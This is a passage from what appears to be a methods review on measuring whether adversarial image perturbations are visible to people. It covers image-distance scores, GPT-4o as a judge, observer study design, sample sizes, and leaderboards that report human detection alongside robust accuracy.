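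Even then, FID would be the wrong tool for testing whether people can see a perturbation. If an attack shuffled a collection of photographs so that every photograph was replaced by a different one, FID would be zero because the collection as a whole would be unchanged, but anyone could see that each picture had changed.

### GPT-4o as a judge

Fazlija and colleagues also tried OpenAI's GPT-4o model in place of their participants. They gave it a version of the participants' instructions and asked it to rate each image on the same scale, where a positive number means real and a negative one means modified. Each request contained one image, without the original. Judging 2,966 images would cost about $4.90, compared with about $293 for a study with people.

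GPT-4o rated 95.8% of the real photographs positively. The table shows how often it rated altered images negatively and how far their average rating fell below that of the real photographs.

| Attack | Altered images that GPT-4o flagged | Rating gap, GPT-4o | Rating gap, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 89.1% | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| cAdv | 90.2% | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Natural Color Fool | 94.7% | 3.3 | 2.7 |
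| DiffAttack | 88.7% | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| AdvPP | 29.5% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| ACA | 61.4% | 2.4 | 1.9 |

GPT-4o flagged only 29.5% of AdvPP's images as modified, but it seems to have told them from real ones about as well as people did. Its false alarm rate was at most 4.2%, which gives a d′ of at least 1.2 for AdvPP, while the participants' ratings correspond to a d′ of about 0.9. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different calculations. A researcher who relied on GPT-4o's verdicts alone could still wrongly declare the attack invisible, because on average GPT-4o rated AdvPP's images as real (+0.50), while people rated them as modified (−0.52).

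The rating gap is therefore a better measure than the share of images flagged. By that measure, GPT-4o ranked AdvPP, ACA and SemAdv in the same order as people did, and rated all three as less obvious than the other attacks. None of the six attacks would have come near the 0.2 margin. GPT-4o matched human judgments better than the FID-style distance did, though six attacks are too few to establish how reliable it is.

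These results don't carry over to newer models, and much more capable ones have replaced GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. A better model might catch most of AdvPP's images and still not be a better substitute for people. If it detects traces that no person would notice, it will reject attacks that people can't see. A, model's ratings need to match human ones, and researchers can check this because Fazlija and colleagues released both the images and the ratings. Running all 9,890 images through a model would cost about $16 at GPT-4o's prices.

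### Optimising against the score

A score that works well on existing attacks can fail once attackers use it to limit their perturbations. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 candidate perturbations, of which 100 are invisible and 900 visible. A fairly good score accepts 95 of the invisible ones and wrongly accepts 45 of the visible ones, so about two-thirds of the perturbations it accepts are invisible. But the attacker keeps only those that fool the model, and stronger perturbations do that more often. If 5 of the 95 invisible perturbations and 40 of the 45 visible ones fool the model, then 89% of the attacker's final images are visibly altered, even though the score is as accurate as before on the full set of candidates.

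Real attacks make this worse because they search for changes instead of choosing from a fixed list. PPGD and LPA use gradients to look for changes that keep LPIPS low and still fool the classifier. LPIPS is itself a neural network, and small changes can distort its output just as they do a classifier's. These attacks can therefore find images that have a low LPIPS distance but look plainly altered to a person.

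The results from Laidlaw and colleagues are consistent with this. Under the same three LPIPS limits, people noticed PPGD in 7%, 9% and 25% of pairs and LPA in 14%, 27% and 45%. LPA was also much better at fooling the classifier. These results aren't proof, because a limit is only a maximum. If PPGD's images tended to stay further below it than LPA's, LPIPS may have ranked the two attacks correctly. Comparing images with equal LPIPS distances would settle this.

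An AI judge has the same weakness. The perturbations that Zhao and colleagues tested on observers were designed to mislead AI models that answer questions about images, and an attacker could aim similar ones at the judge. So a paper that uses a score or judge in its attack can't also use it as evidence that the attack is invisible. A different score is somewhat better evidence, but two scores that use similar networks may be wrong in the same cases.

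### What scores can still do

Scores are useful for screening. If GPT-4o flags 90% of an attack's images, as it did for cAdv, the attack is probably not ready for a study with paid observers. Scores can also identify an attack's most heavily altered images for human review, or show that a code change has made the perturbations larger. For different strengths of the same noise attack, ℓ2 or PSNR will usually rank the images in roughly the right order.

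Researchers need human observers to establish that a low image-distance score means a change is invisible. They can collect human judgements on a sample of the attack's images, find the score below which people stop noticing the changes, and apply that threshold to the rest. They would have to check the threshold again if they changed the attack, the kind of image or the viewing conditions.

A score can be less accurate when used to train a defence, because it only has to cover a wide range of changes and needn't be right about each one. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a classifier against perturbations with limited LPIPS distance, then tested it with the five attacks that don't use LPIPS, none of which were included in its training. It withstood all five on 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% for the best classifier trained in another way.

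## Designing a study that can support the claim

A researcher who wants to call an attack invisible has to run a study with human observers, and the claim determines most of the study's design. Testing claim (a), that people can't tell an altered image from its original, requires showing observers both images, but the study has to withhold the original to test claim (b), that people don't notice a change in the altered image alone.

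### Images

The study should use a random sample of the adversarial images that fool the model. Researchers run the attack on randomly chosen photographs that the model labels correctly, save the results as ordinary 8-bit files, keep every file that still fools the model, and have a computer draw the sample. Simple random sampling can miss some classes, so Redgrave and Czajka drew five images at random from each class in their test set, for a total of 1,000.

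Collecting more answers does little to make up for having few people photographed. Xu and colleagues collected 780 answers at each budget, but all were about 30 photographs, three of each of ten people. If those ten people happened to have unusually smooth skin, recruiting more volunteers would not have corrected the bias.

The sample should include attacks on both ordinary and robust models, because an attack may have to change an image more to fool a robust one. The cleanest comparison uses photographs on which the attack fooled both models. But the attack may fool the robust model on only a few, unusual photographs, so the study also needs a separate random sample of successful attacks on each model.

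An international standard for judging high-quality image compression, ISO/IEC (2026), suggests adding "challenge images" that represent the worst cases. For adversarial noise, these might be clear skies, plain walls and faces. Researchers should report the results for these images separately, because mixing them into the random sample would make the attack look more visible than it usually is.

Researchers should publish the altered images, the originals and every individual answer. Others can then repeat the study with a stricter task, or check whether a few images account for most of the correct answers.

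### Display

The same file can look clean or grainy depending on its size on the screen and the viewer's distance, so researchers should fix both and report them. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) describes an interface that enlarges every image to 256 by 256 pixels by repeating pixels, which avoids blurring the noise. Each pixel of a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image becomes an 8-by-8 block, but a 28-pixel-wide MNIST digit doesn't fit evenly, so some of its pixels become 9 screen pixels wide and others 10. The paper doesn't give a viewing distance, and 256 pixels are wider on some screens than on others, so readers can't work out how large the images looked. Vision researchers usually report the angle that an image fills at the eye. Elsayed and colleagues seated people 61 cm from an image 15.24 cm wide, which gives 14.2 degrees. For photographs at full size, the ISO/IEC standard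 recommends one screen pixel for each image pixel. Bit depth matters at the smallest perturbation budgets, because a monitor with only 64 brightness levels per colour channel can't directly display a change of one step in 256.

### Task

#### With the original

The best task for claim (a) is a forced choice with a labelled original. Observers see the original and two other pictures, one an exact copy and one altered, and must pick the altered one.

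If the original is not labelled, people may see a difference between two pictures and still not know which is the original. The user study by Bhattad and colleagues has this weakness, and so does the task in *Learning to Observe* (2019). Observers in that task saw a photograph beside a version with one object made lighter or darker, in random order, and had to say which was the original.

Alternating the two images in the same place, as in a flicker test, lets observers compare them with less eye movement and short-term memory, according to *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images* (Testolina, Jenadeleh et al., 2024). The ISO/IEC standard uses two versions of this test. In one, the software switches between the original and the test image every tenth of a second. In the other, observers hold down a button to see the original and can press it at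 most twice a second.

In *Subjective Assessment of Global Picture-wise Just Noticeable Difference*, Lin, Jenadeleh and colleagues also estimate that a flicker display is about twice as sensitive as a side-by-side one. In their laboratory, people typically noticed flicker once JPEG compression reached level 60 to 70 on a 100-level scale. Online workers who compared images side by side placed level 70 only about half a just-noticeable difference below the original. The estimate is rough because the online workers saw cropped images on their own screens. They also had to choose the better-looking image, and light compression can make a picture look better.

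Au, Allison and Wilcox (2025), in *Forced Choice Methods for Assessing Visual Fidelity*, compared flicker with ordinary viewing for 3D images and video. They concluded that a flicker test is very unlikely to miss changes people would see in ordinary viewing, but may reveal changes they would not. Passing a flicker test is therefore excellent support for claim (a), but researchers who care about ordinary viewing should also plan a side-by-side test.

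Both versions in the standard also let observers answer "not sure". Testolina and colleagues counted each such answer as half a vote for either side, and cited evidence that the option makes the task less tiring. This works well for ranking compression methods. Leaving the option out is safer when testing a claim of invisibility, because a person with a faint but correct suspicion might press "not sure" and pull the score towards 50%, making the perturbation seem harder to see than it is.

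#### Without the original

For claim (b), observers can judge single images as altered or unaltered. Half of the images should be unaltered, so that researchers can calculate d′, and no observer should see two versions of the same picture. A rating scale gives more information per answer than yes or no because it separates a strong suspicion from a slight one. However, the average rating also depends on observers' confidence, as in SCOOTER.

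Participants could instead be shown two different photographs, one of them altered, and be forced to choose which one was altered. This forced choice removes the false-alarm problem and still keeps the altered photograph's original hidden. But people rarely see images in pairs, and the unaltered photograph gives participants a standard for comparison.

#### Naming the object

Testing claim (d), label preservation, requires a separate task in which people name the object. In Borji's interface, participants see one image at a time with a button for each class and one for "Cannot tell". They have no time limit and can't return to an earlier image. No participant sees two altered versions of the same picture.

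The "Cannot tell" button is more useful here than in a test of visibility, because it separates people who recognise an object from those who guess correctly. In Borji's pilot study, five participants judged CIFAR-10 images with perturbations so large that they often couldn't name the object, although the model still could. At the two largest sizes, participants chose "Cannot tell" 78% and 83% of the time and named the right class 9% and 8% of the time. Without the button, participants who recognised nothing would still have been right about 10% of the time by guessing among the ten classes.

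### Observers

A study should test untrained observers if its claim is about ordinary viewers, and trained observers if it is about inspectors. If trained observers can't see a perturbation, untrained ones almost certainly can't either, so a study that can include only one group should train it.

The ISO/IEC standard recommends at least six practice questions, with pictures that don't appear in the main test. Observers are told when they make a mistake and try again until they get it right. For a strict test, the practice images should come from the attack itself, with a perturbation budget large enough to make the pattern obvious. SCOOTER's practice images were hand-made edits, which suits a claim about inspectors who have never seen the attack.

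Researchers can also tell observers after every answer whether it was right. Observers may then learn to recognise a pattern they would otherwise have overlooked, so a score that stays near 50% despite this feedback is much better evidence of invisibility. Researchers should check whether accuracy rises during the session, because if it does, the average will understate what an experienced inspector can do.

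The standard calls for observers with normal colour vision, which Fazlija and colleagues also tested, and, in laboratory studies, normal sharpness of vision. It favours observers aged 18 to 30 because sharpness declines with age. Using younger observers makes the test stricter, but the results would be less typical of the general public.

#### Catch trials

Careless answers are a particular danger in these studies because they move accuracy towards 50%. Suppose attentive observers score 58%, but 40% of answers come from people clicking at random. The combined score is then 54.8%, so the attack would appear to meet a 55% limit that it fails with attentive observers.

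A share of 40% is plausible, as the failed Mechanical Turk run by Liu and colleagues showed. Testolina and colleagues also recruited on Mechanical Turk and included questions that paired an original picture with its most distorted version. They kept a set of answers only if at least 70% of the responses to these questions were correct. This left 423 of 778 participants in the study with flicker and 208 of 352 in the one without. Participants shown two identical pictures had chosen the right-hand one noticeably more often, but this imbalance disappeared after the filtering, so careless participants had probably caused it.

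Even a strict filter lets through some people who click at random, since they have about a 6% chance of getting at least 14 of 20 obvious pairs (70%) right.

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022), fifty Mechanical Turk workers looked for perturbations designed to disturb the responses of neurons in a brain area that helps to recognise objects. At the perturbation size in question, they were right 51% of the time, where chance was 50%. Every tenth trial showed an obvious pair, which could reveal whether the workers were looking. This makes the result more credible than the same score without such trials.

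Image pairs with obvious differences only show that observers are paying attention. A study should also include faint changes known to be visible, to check that its screens and instructions allow people to see small differences. If observers can't find a perturbation of 16/255 from the same attack, their failure to find one of 2/255 is weak evidence that it is imperceptible.

### Several budgets and a detection curve

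Testing several budgets shows where a perturbation starts to become visible. Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, provide a good model, although they tested ordinary distortions instead of adversarial ones. They chose distorted images at 20 levels of severity. Five observers saw each level 15 times beside the original and had to pick the distorted image, which gave 20 × 15 × 5 = 1,500 forced choices. The team then fitted this curve to the share of correct answers:

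p(x) = ½ + ½ / (1 + e^(−k(x − τ)))

Here x is the severity of the distortion, τ is the threshold and k is the steepness of the curve. Accuracy rises from 50%, when people are guessing, to 100%. At x = τ it is 75%, as expected if people see the change half the time and guess the other half. On a scale from 0 (no visible distortion) to 1 (the worst in the collection), the threshold was 0.44 ± 0.05.

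For an attack, x would be the perturbation budget. People still see half of the changes at the 75% threshold, so a budget set there is not invisible. The budget at which accuracy is only 55% is lower, at x = τ − 2.2/k. In an invented example with a threshold of 5 steps, this budget is 2.8 steps if the steepness is 1 per step, but 0.6 steps if the steepness is half that. Two attacks can therefore have the same threshold but very different invisible budgets, so a paper should report the steepness too.

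The second invented curve is also flawed, because it gives an accuracy of 54% at a budget of zero, where there is no change to see and nobody can do better than 50%. *Learning to Observe* uses the Weibull curve instead, which starts at exactly 50% and is safer for small budgets. It also fits a separate curve for each observer and image, then averages the thresholds across observers. Combining all the answers before fitting produces a curve that is flatter than most observers' individual curves, because some people start to see the change at smaller budgets than others.

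Five observers with 300 answers each can establish a threshold for those five people but give little idea of how much other people vary. Such a study also can't show that a particular budget is invisible. Each level has only 75 answers, so its accuracy has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, more than the difference between 50% and 55%. A sensible plan is to fit a curve in a pilot study, use it to choose a budget that looks invisible, and then test that budget with many more people.

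Researchers can't use a threshold measured on other kinds of images. Earlier experiments with simple artificial patterns found that people notice a sideways shift of 0.024 degrees, but with natural photographs, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues measured a threshold of 0.23 degrees, nearly ten times as large.

The ISO/IEC standard recommends between 4 and 20 levels and suggests choosing them with a small pilot. For adversarial attacks, the researchers also have to run the attack again at each budget, because a fainter copy of a successful perturbation may not fool the model. They should fit the curve only to photographs on which the attack succeeded at every budget. Otherwise, the smallest budgets would include only the photographs that are easiest to attack, and noise might be unusually easy or hard to see in them.

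### Rules to fix in advance

Before collecting the main data, the researchers should publish the margin, the number of answers they will collect, the rules for excluding people and the planned analysis. If they chose the margin afterwards, they could always find one that the attack meets. ISO/IEC (2015), an older compression standard, also tests whether observers can distinguish two images against a level set beforehand. Checking the results after every few participants and stopping as soon as the attack passes would raise the risk of a false pass well above the stated 5%.

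Observers should be excluded only for their answers on catch trials, never for their answers on the images under test. The second stage of data cleaning in the ISO/IEC standard removes outliers, which makes sense for measuring how good a compressed image looks to a typical person. In a test of invisibility, though, an outlier may be the one observer who can see the perturbation, and removing that person would discard the evidence that it is visible.

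If the original is labelled, the analysis needs only one test, of whether accuracy is below the margin. If observers have to guess which of two unlabelled pictures was altered, it needs both sides of an equivalence test, because people who see a difference may consistently pick the wrong picture and score well below 50%. This can happen, for instance, when the attack makes the altered picture look sharper.

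#### How many answers

A margin of 55% is fairly strict. It corresponds to a d′ of about 0.18 in an ordinary two-way forced choice, or to people seeing one change in ten and guessing the rest. Suppose the researchers accept a 5% risk of passing an attack whose true accuracy is 55%, and want an 80% chance of passing one that nobody can see. The number of answers they need is roughly

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.25 / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 620

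In the formula, 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-curve values for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The variance of a single guess is 0.25, and the denominator is the squared difference between the margin and the true accuracy. With 620 answers, the attack passes if observers get at most 320 right, or 51.6%.

The required number depends heavily on this distance:

| Margin | Answers needed if true accuracy is 50% | Answers needed if true accuracy is 52% |
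|---|---|---|
| 60% | 155 | 240 |
| 55% | 620 | 1,700 |
| 52.5% | 2,500 | 62,000 |

An attack with a true accuracy of 52% is within the 55% margin, but a study with 620 answers would probably fail to show this. Researchers who suspect that a few changes are visible should plan for the right-hand column.

The formula also assumes answers are independent, which isn't true if some images are easier than others or some people have sharper eyes. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per image or per person and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same group. For example, if everyone can see the change in 10% of the images and nobody can see it in the rest, accuracy is 55% and ρ is about 0.09. With 12 answers per image, the variance doubles, so the study needs about 1,240 answers instead of 620.

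Even the larger number of answers is practical to collect. Twenty-five people judging 50 pairs each would give 1,250 answers. The ISO/IEC standard allows up to 30 seconds per comparison without automatic flicker, so each session would last at most 25 minutes, the longest the standard recommends without a break.

Spreading the answers over more images is better still. If the 1,250 answers cover 300 images, each image has only about four, and differences between images add less than 30% to the variance in the example above. But each person still gives 50 answers, and a correlation of just 0.02 between answers from the same person would double the variance. Recruiting 125 people to judge ten pairs each would reduce this problem, although each would also need practice and catch trials.

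### The worst images and the best observers

Average accuracy can hide a few plainly altered images, just as SCOOTER's average ratings can. If people can see the changes in 3% of an attack's images and guess on the rest, their accuracy is only 51.5%. But if an attacker sends 100 images past an inspector, there is a 95% chance that at least one is visibly altered, and one may be enough to expose the attack.

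Average accuracy in a two-choice test is 55% if one person in ten sees every change and the others see none and guess. If ten people chosen at random from this group each look at an image, there is a 65% chance that at least one will notice the change. A claim that nobody can see the perturbations therefore needs results for individual images and observers.

To find the images whose changes are easiest to see, researchers need many answers about each image. With 60 random images and 20 answers per image, that means 1,200 answers, about as many as for the test of the average. They could then show a new group every image that at least 13 of the 20 people got right. This first round would pick out about 90% of the images in which half of all people can see the change. Because of lucky guesses, it would also pick out about 13% of the images with invisible changes, or about eight if the changes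 in all 60 were invisible. The new group should clear most of those.

As with randomly drawn example figures, if a study finds no detectable change in 60 images, up to about 5% of all the attack's images could still have one. The true limit is slightly higher because the first round can miss some detectable changes. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 images with no detectable change. Concentrating 20 answers on each image also makes the average less precise, so a study that needs both results should collect more answers or use two separate samples.

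The top scorers also need a second test, with new images. If 25 people guess at random on 50 pairs each, the highest score will typically be about 64%. Someone who scores 64% again probably sees some of the changes.

Lin and colleagues use the satisfied user ratio, the share of people who see no difference between an image and its compressed version. This measure would suit attack papers, which could report it for their attacks alongside the average accuracy.

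### A glance or an inspection

In all the tasks so far, people are looking for a change. Many attacks only have to go unnoticed by people who are busy with something else, and these people may miss changes they could easily see if they were looking.

*When Agents See Differently* (2026) used the same images to measure whether people notice a perturbation on their own and whether they can see it once they know where to look. Its attack adds faint text to the top of a phone app's screen to mislead an AI system that operates the phone. Of 186 people who looked at screenshots, 88.7% reported nothing abnormal. The others mentioned things like a missing back button, and nobody noticed the text. After learning where to look, 37.1% still couldn't see it, about 21.5% saw it only after brightening or enlarging the picture, and the remaining 41% or so saw it without those adjustments.

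The first result is good evidence that people don't notice the text at a glance. None of the 186 did, so the true rate among similar people is probably below 2%. The second result is evidence against any claim that people can't see the text. However, nobody looked at a screen without the text, so some of the 41% may only have thought they saw it.

A test of casual viewing works only once per person, because people start inspecting images closely once they are asked about anything unusual. The study therefore needs many participants who each see one altered image, and a second group who see the unaltered version. The researchers should disguise the study's purpose, give participants another task, and ask a general question before mentioning any alteration.

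Showing an image very briefly does not reproduce a casual glance. Short exposure limits what the eye can take in, whereas a distracted person may look straight at a change for several seconds without noticing it. Elsayed and colleagues displayed each picture for 63 milliseconds, but their participants knew when and where it would appear and were concentrating on it.

#### Drivers in virtual reality

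In *Avara*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues had 89 licensed drivers ride in a simulated self-driving car while wearing a virtual-reality headset that tracked their eyes. The recruitment notice described a test of how easy such a car is to operate, so the drivers had no reason to look for altered signs.

The car came to a normal stop sign, a dirty one and one altered by an attack. It stopped at the first two and drove past the third, as if the attack had worked. Drivers could take control at any time. After this drive, they learned about adversarial attacks from examples that weren't in the test, then repeated the drive.

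At the altered sign, 42% of the drivers took control on the first drive and 64% on the second. The share who correctly reported that the car had behaved abnormally there rose from 64% to 84%.

These results are weaker evidence about the visibility of the attack than they seem, because a driver who notices that the car isn't slowing down for a stop sign has a good reason to brake even if the sign looks normal. One participant took control at every junction and explained that they could never fully trust such a car. To isolate the effect of the sign's appearance, the study would need drives in which the car ignores a normal sign and others in which it stops at an altered one.

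The rise on the second drive is also hard to attribute to the lesson, because by then everyone had seen the car ignore a stop sign. A comparison group that drove twice without the lesson would have helped.

Drivers also rated how abnormal each sign looked on a five-point scale. The altered signs averaged 3.60 and the dirty ones 2.28. This is more direct evidence that the alterations were visible. But the drivers could watch a recording of their drive while they answered, so the ratings may partly reflect a deliberate second look rather than what they noticed on the road.

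The pilot studies show how much such results depend on the setting. In one, people often started braking when they saw a red shape in the distance and paid little attention to the sign as they came closer. Many also had trouble making out the altered pattern in the dim light. Before the main study, Ma and colleagues brightened the scene and cut the car's speed from 45 to 30 miles per hour. These changes gave drivers a fairer chance to see the signs, but the results apply to a well-lit road at 30 miles per hour. Drivers might miss far more at dusk or at higher speeds.

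## Reporting visibility together with robust accuracy

Few observer studies also test how well models withstand an attack, and robustness leaderboards involve no observers. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka measured the robust accuracy of classifiers that tell 200 bird species apart, at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, and also showed people photographs from the same collection, perturbed at the same budgets.

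### Accuracy and detection in one table

The classifiers below are all ResNet50 networks, trained in different ways. In standard adversarial training, the network learns from photographs that PGD has altered. Redgrave and Czajka's method does not alter the pixels that matter most for recognising the bird. In the version shown here, a second network marks those pixels in a "salience map". Friendly adversarial training (FAT), an older method, uses the mildest perturbations that still fool the network. Each accuracy is measured under AutoAttack and averaged over five training runs.

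| | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.7% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard adversarial training | 34.6% | 27.8% | 22.2% | 13.4% | 4.6% |
| Computed salience maps | 57.2% | 44.0% | 31.7% | 13.7% | 1.6% |
| FAT | 53.2% | 44.0% | 35.3% | 20.9% | 5.6% |
| Images that observers flagged | Probably few | Very few | A minority | Most | Over 80% |

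A leaderboard with a single budget of 8/255 would rank standard adversarial training above the salience method. But the salience method leads by almost ten points at 2/255, and the two are level at 4/255, where the perturbations become easy to see. Someone worried about changes that people miss would therefore choose the salience method, despite its lower rank.

FAT is the best of the three methods at budgets of 2, 4 and 8/255 and ties with the salience method at 1/255, which complicates the comparison between the other two.

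The salience method's lead over standard training at low budgets also comes from its higher accuracy on unaltered photographs. At 2/255, it correctly labels only 55% of the images it got right without an attack, compared with 64% for standard training and 66% for FAT.

The plainest result concerns the ordinary network. Its accuracy falls from 73.7% to 0.2% at a budget where people almost never noticed the change.

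Reversals like this also occur on CIFAR-10, the dataset used by the best-known leaderboard. With a ResNet-18, Redgrave and Czajka found that FAT gave higher accuracy than standard training at 2/255 (65.3% vs. 62.1%) but lower accuracy at 8/255 (23.0% vs. 28.4%). They didn't test observers on those images.

#### What the table can't show

The bottom row doesn't correspond to any of the rows above it, because the photographs that people judged came from attacks on one ResNet50 and one DenseNet121, not from a separate attack on each classifier in the table. An attack on a robust network may produce a pattern that is easier or harder to see than one from an attack on an ordinary network. We therefore can't tell from the table in how many of FAT's failures at 4/255 an observer would have noticed the perturbation.

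Redgrave and Czajka trained all the adversarial models against perturbations of 8/255, so the comparison also does not show the best possible defence at each budget. A model trained against 2/255 might well beat all of them at 2/255, since it would not have to give up accuracy to resist changes four times as large.

### What a leaderboard entry would need

A leaderboard would need five fields to let readers make this kind of comparison for any model. Some describe the model, and others describe what people see.

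| Field | Contents | When to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy curve | Accuracy without an attack and at several budgets, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 | For every model |
| Smallest successful perturbations | The smallest change found for each test image, and the attack that found it | For every model |
| Detection curve | How often people see the change at each budget, with false alarm rates or forced-choice scores | For each dataset and type of attack |
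| Label check | How often people still give the altered image its original label | For each dataset and type of attack |
| Source of the human data | The models attacked, the display, the observers and the date | With each human study |

For years, researchers have recommended reporting accuracy at several perturbation budgets. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019), Christina Göpfert proposed plotting accuracy against the size of the perturbation. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) looked at 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences and found that 12 gave results for only one budget.

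The choice of budget can greatly change a ranking. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models at ten sizes of ℓ2 perturbation, and 17 moved by at least five places. All ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two places under ℓ∞. These figures probably overstate the problem for a typical leaderboard, because some of the CIFAR-10 models were trained against quite different kinds of perturbation. The budgets also extend beyond the standard ones, to sizes at which perturbations are even easier to see.

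A curve can also reveal a failed attack, because true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks classifiers that read ballots, one network scored 0% at a budget of 64/255 but 45.3% at 255/255, so the attack must have missed mistakes at the larger budget.

Attacks that search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification give robust accuracy at every budget, because accuracy at a given budget is the share of images that need a larger change. For example, the results show whether a model that fails at 8/255 would also have failed at 1/255.

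Scionis and colleagues combined several such attacks and measured their computation in forward and backward passes through the model. Their largest combination uses 12,000 passes per image. AutoAttack used up to 6,691 for a single ℓ∞ budget on the models they held back for testing, so running it at four budgets could take more than 25,000. At the standard ℓ∞ budget, AutoAttack was still stronger by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The new combination uses only gradient-based attacks, so it could overestimate the robustness of a defence that just hides its gradients. A leaderboard should keep AutoAttack at its usual budget and use the new combination for the rest of the curve.

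The list should give the sizes measured on the saved 8-bit files.

**Leaderboards should report a detection curve for each dataset.** *Busting the Paper Ballot* calls perturbations of up to 8/255 imperceptible on ballot images, based on an example figure. On bird photographs, people flagged over 80% of images at that budget. Both statements could be true, since the images, attacks and viewing conditions differ, but a leaderboard that applied the number from one dataset to the other would mislead its readers.

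A results table should always have separate columns for whether the attacked images keep their labels and whether people can see the perturbations. For the leading CIFAR-10 model at 8/255, the label entry would cite the check by Bartoldson and colleagues, who judged 7.3% of the attacked test images invalid, and the visibility entry would read "not tested".

#### Combining the curves

Laidlaw and colleagues plotted attack success against visibility to compare attacks. A leaderboard could combine the same two kinds of evidence to compare defences. Let dᵢ be the smallest successful perturbation for image i, and s(d) the share of changes of size d that people see. The share of test images on which an attack succeeds unseen is then roughly

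U = (1/n) Σ [1 − s(dᵢ)]

where n is the number of test images and the sum covers those that the model labels correctly without an attack. Subtracting U from the model's ordinary accuracy gives an estimate of its accuracy when an attack counts as failed if somebody sees it.

Suppose people see none of the changes at 1/255, 10% at 2/255, 50% at 4/255 and 80% at 8/255. These rates are invented, but they fit the pattern in the bird study. An attack on the salience model first succeeds at 1/255 on 13.2% of the test images, at 2/255 on another 12.3%, at 4/255 on 18.0% and at 8/255 on 12.0%. Multiplying each share by the fraction of changes that go unseen gives 13.2 + 11.1 + 9.0 + 2.4 = 35.7% unseen successes, which leaves 57.2 − 35.7 = 21.5%. The same calculation gives 16.6% for standard adversarial training and 25.9% for FAT.

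The result depends on the detection curve. If people detected no perturbations up to 4/255 and still detected 80% of them at 8/255, standard training would score slightly higher than the salience method, 11.6% to 11.3%. A leaderboard therefore shouldn't publish this figure if the curve is a guess.

The result would be an estimate even with a measured curve, because it assumes that a change of a given size is equally visible in every photograph and that an attacker would choose the smallest successful change. It also treats images that are still classified correctly after an attack at 8/255 as safe.

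For the same reason, an average over the whole accuracy curve doesn't measure protection against changes people can't see. Scionis and colleagues propose such an average, which compares each model with the best result on each image. It avoids the need to choose a perturbation budget, but it gives an increase in perturbation size the same weight whether nobody or everybody can see the change.

### What a paper can say at each level of evidence

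A paper can describe its attack honestly without an observer study, unless it claims that people can't see the changes. The statements below use invented results.

| Evidence | What the paper could write |
|---|---|
| None | All perturbations stay within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. We did not test whether people can see them. |
| Inspection by the researchers | One of us compared 59 randomly chosen images with their originals at full size and saw no change. We did not test other observers. |
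| Image-distance score | The mean LPIPS distance, computed with AlexNet, is 0.09. This measures distortion, not visibility. |
| Label check | Most observers gave 291 of 300 random altered images their original label. We did not ask whether the images looked altered. |
| Detection curve from another study | In an earlier study of this dataset and attack, people saw about 10% of changes at this budget. Those images came from attacks on other models. |
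| Small observer study | Twenty observers flagged 30% of altered and 12% of unaltered images (d′ = 0.65), so some changes were visible. |
| Full study | With the original for comparison, 125 trained observers picked the altered image in 50.6% of 1,250 forced choices, significantly below the 55% limit we had set in advance. At this budget, the changes were invisible to them by that standard on a desktop monitor at full size. |

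Even the last statement applies only to the images, attack, model and budget in the study, so the paper should name them beside it. Fazlija and colleagues offer a ready-made paragraph for reporting a SCOOTER study. It covers the number of participants, their pay, the reasons for excluding others and the equivalence margin, but researchers still have to write the conclusion themselves.

*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) shows that a benchmark can make careful claims about visibility. It contains 72,000 adversarial images for testing software that detects AI-generated pictures, with perturbation budgets of 8, 16 and 32/255. The team measured LPIPS and SSIM at each budget. At 8/255, the average SSIM was 0.85 and the average LPIPS 0.09, which another paper might have presented as proof that the perturbations were invisible. The team instead explained that low distortion doesn't establish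 "human imperceptibility" and did not call the perturbations imperceptible.

### The cost of human data

A SCOOTER study costs about £215. Of this, £135 goes to the fifty participants, who each receive £2.70 for 18 minutes' work. In the three studies of diffusion attacks, payments to people who failed a check add about £30. The remaining £50 or so presumably covers the recruitment site's fee and people who dropped out for other reasons. The cost may need to rise a little, because participants took about 23 minutes when the altered images were hard to spot.

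Running one such study for each of the 186 RobustBench models in *VanillaBench*, with a single attack at a single perturbation budget, would cost about £40,000. Generating new images also takes computing time. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that repeating their six experiments on a second classifier would cost about $1,750 in participant costs, and that one of the attacks alone would take 124 hours on a graphics processor.

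A detection curve that a whole leaderboard can share is much cheaper. At £9 an hour, 1,250 forced choices of up to 30 seconds each would cost about £94 in pay, or £150 if other expenses were in the same proportion as in SCOOTER. Testing four perturbation budgets would cost £600. Even if practice questions and catch trials doubled that, the total would be £1,200 for each dataset and attack.

#### Can one curve serve many models?

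Researchers already reuse human data when every model sees the same images. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) tests models on 17 sets of distorted images, for which 90 people had given 85,120 answers. Nobody has to repeat those trials for a new model.

Attacks make new adversarial images for each model. A benchmark can avoid this by fixing the images in advance, as RAID does by attacking seven detectors at once. People could judge such a set once, and the results would apply to any later model tested on it. However, the fixed images are a weaker attack. At 16/255, attacks aimed directly at each of the seven detectors cut their scores for separating real from generated pictures by at least 93.7%, while the fixed images cut the scores of nine other detectors by 12.6% to 81.1%. A model could therefore do well on the fixed set and still fail under an invisible change designed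 for it.

Attacks that look alike could also share one detection curve. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) does this for ordinary image damage, because testing people on every kind would cost too much. It applies human results for one type of blur to another type that looks similar, but not to changes in brightness.

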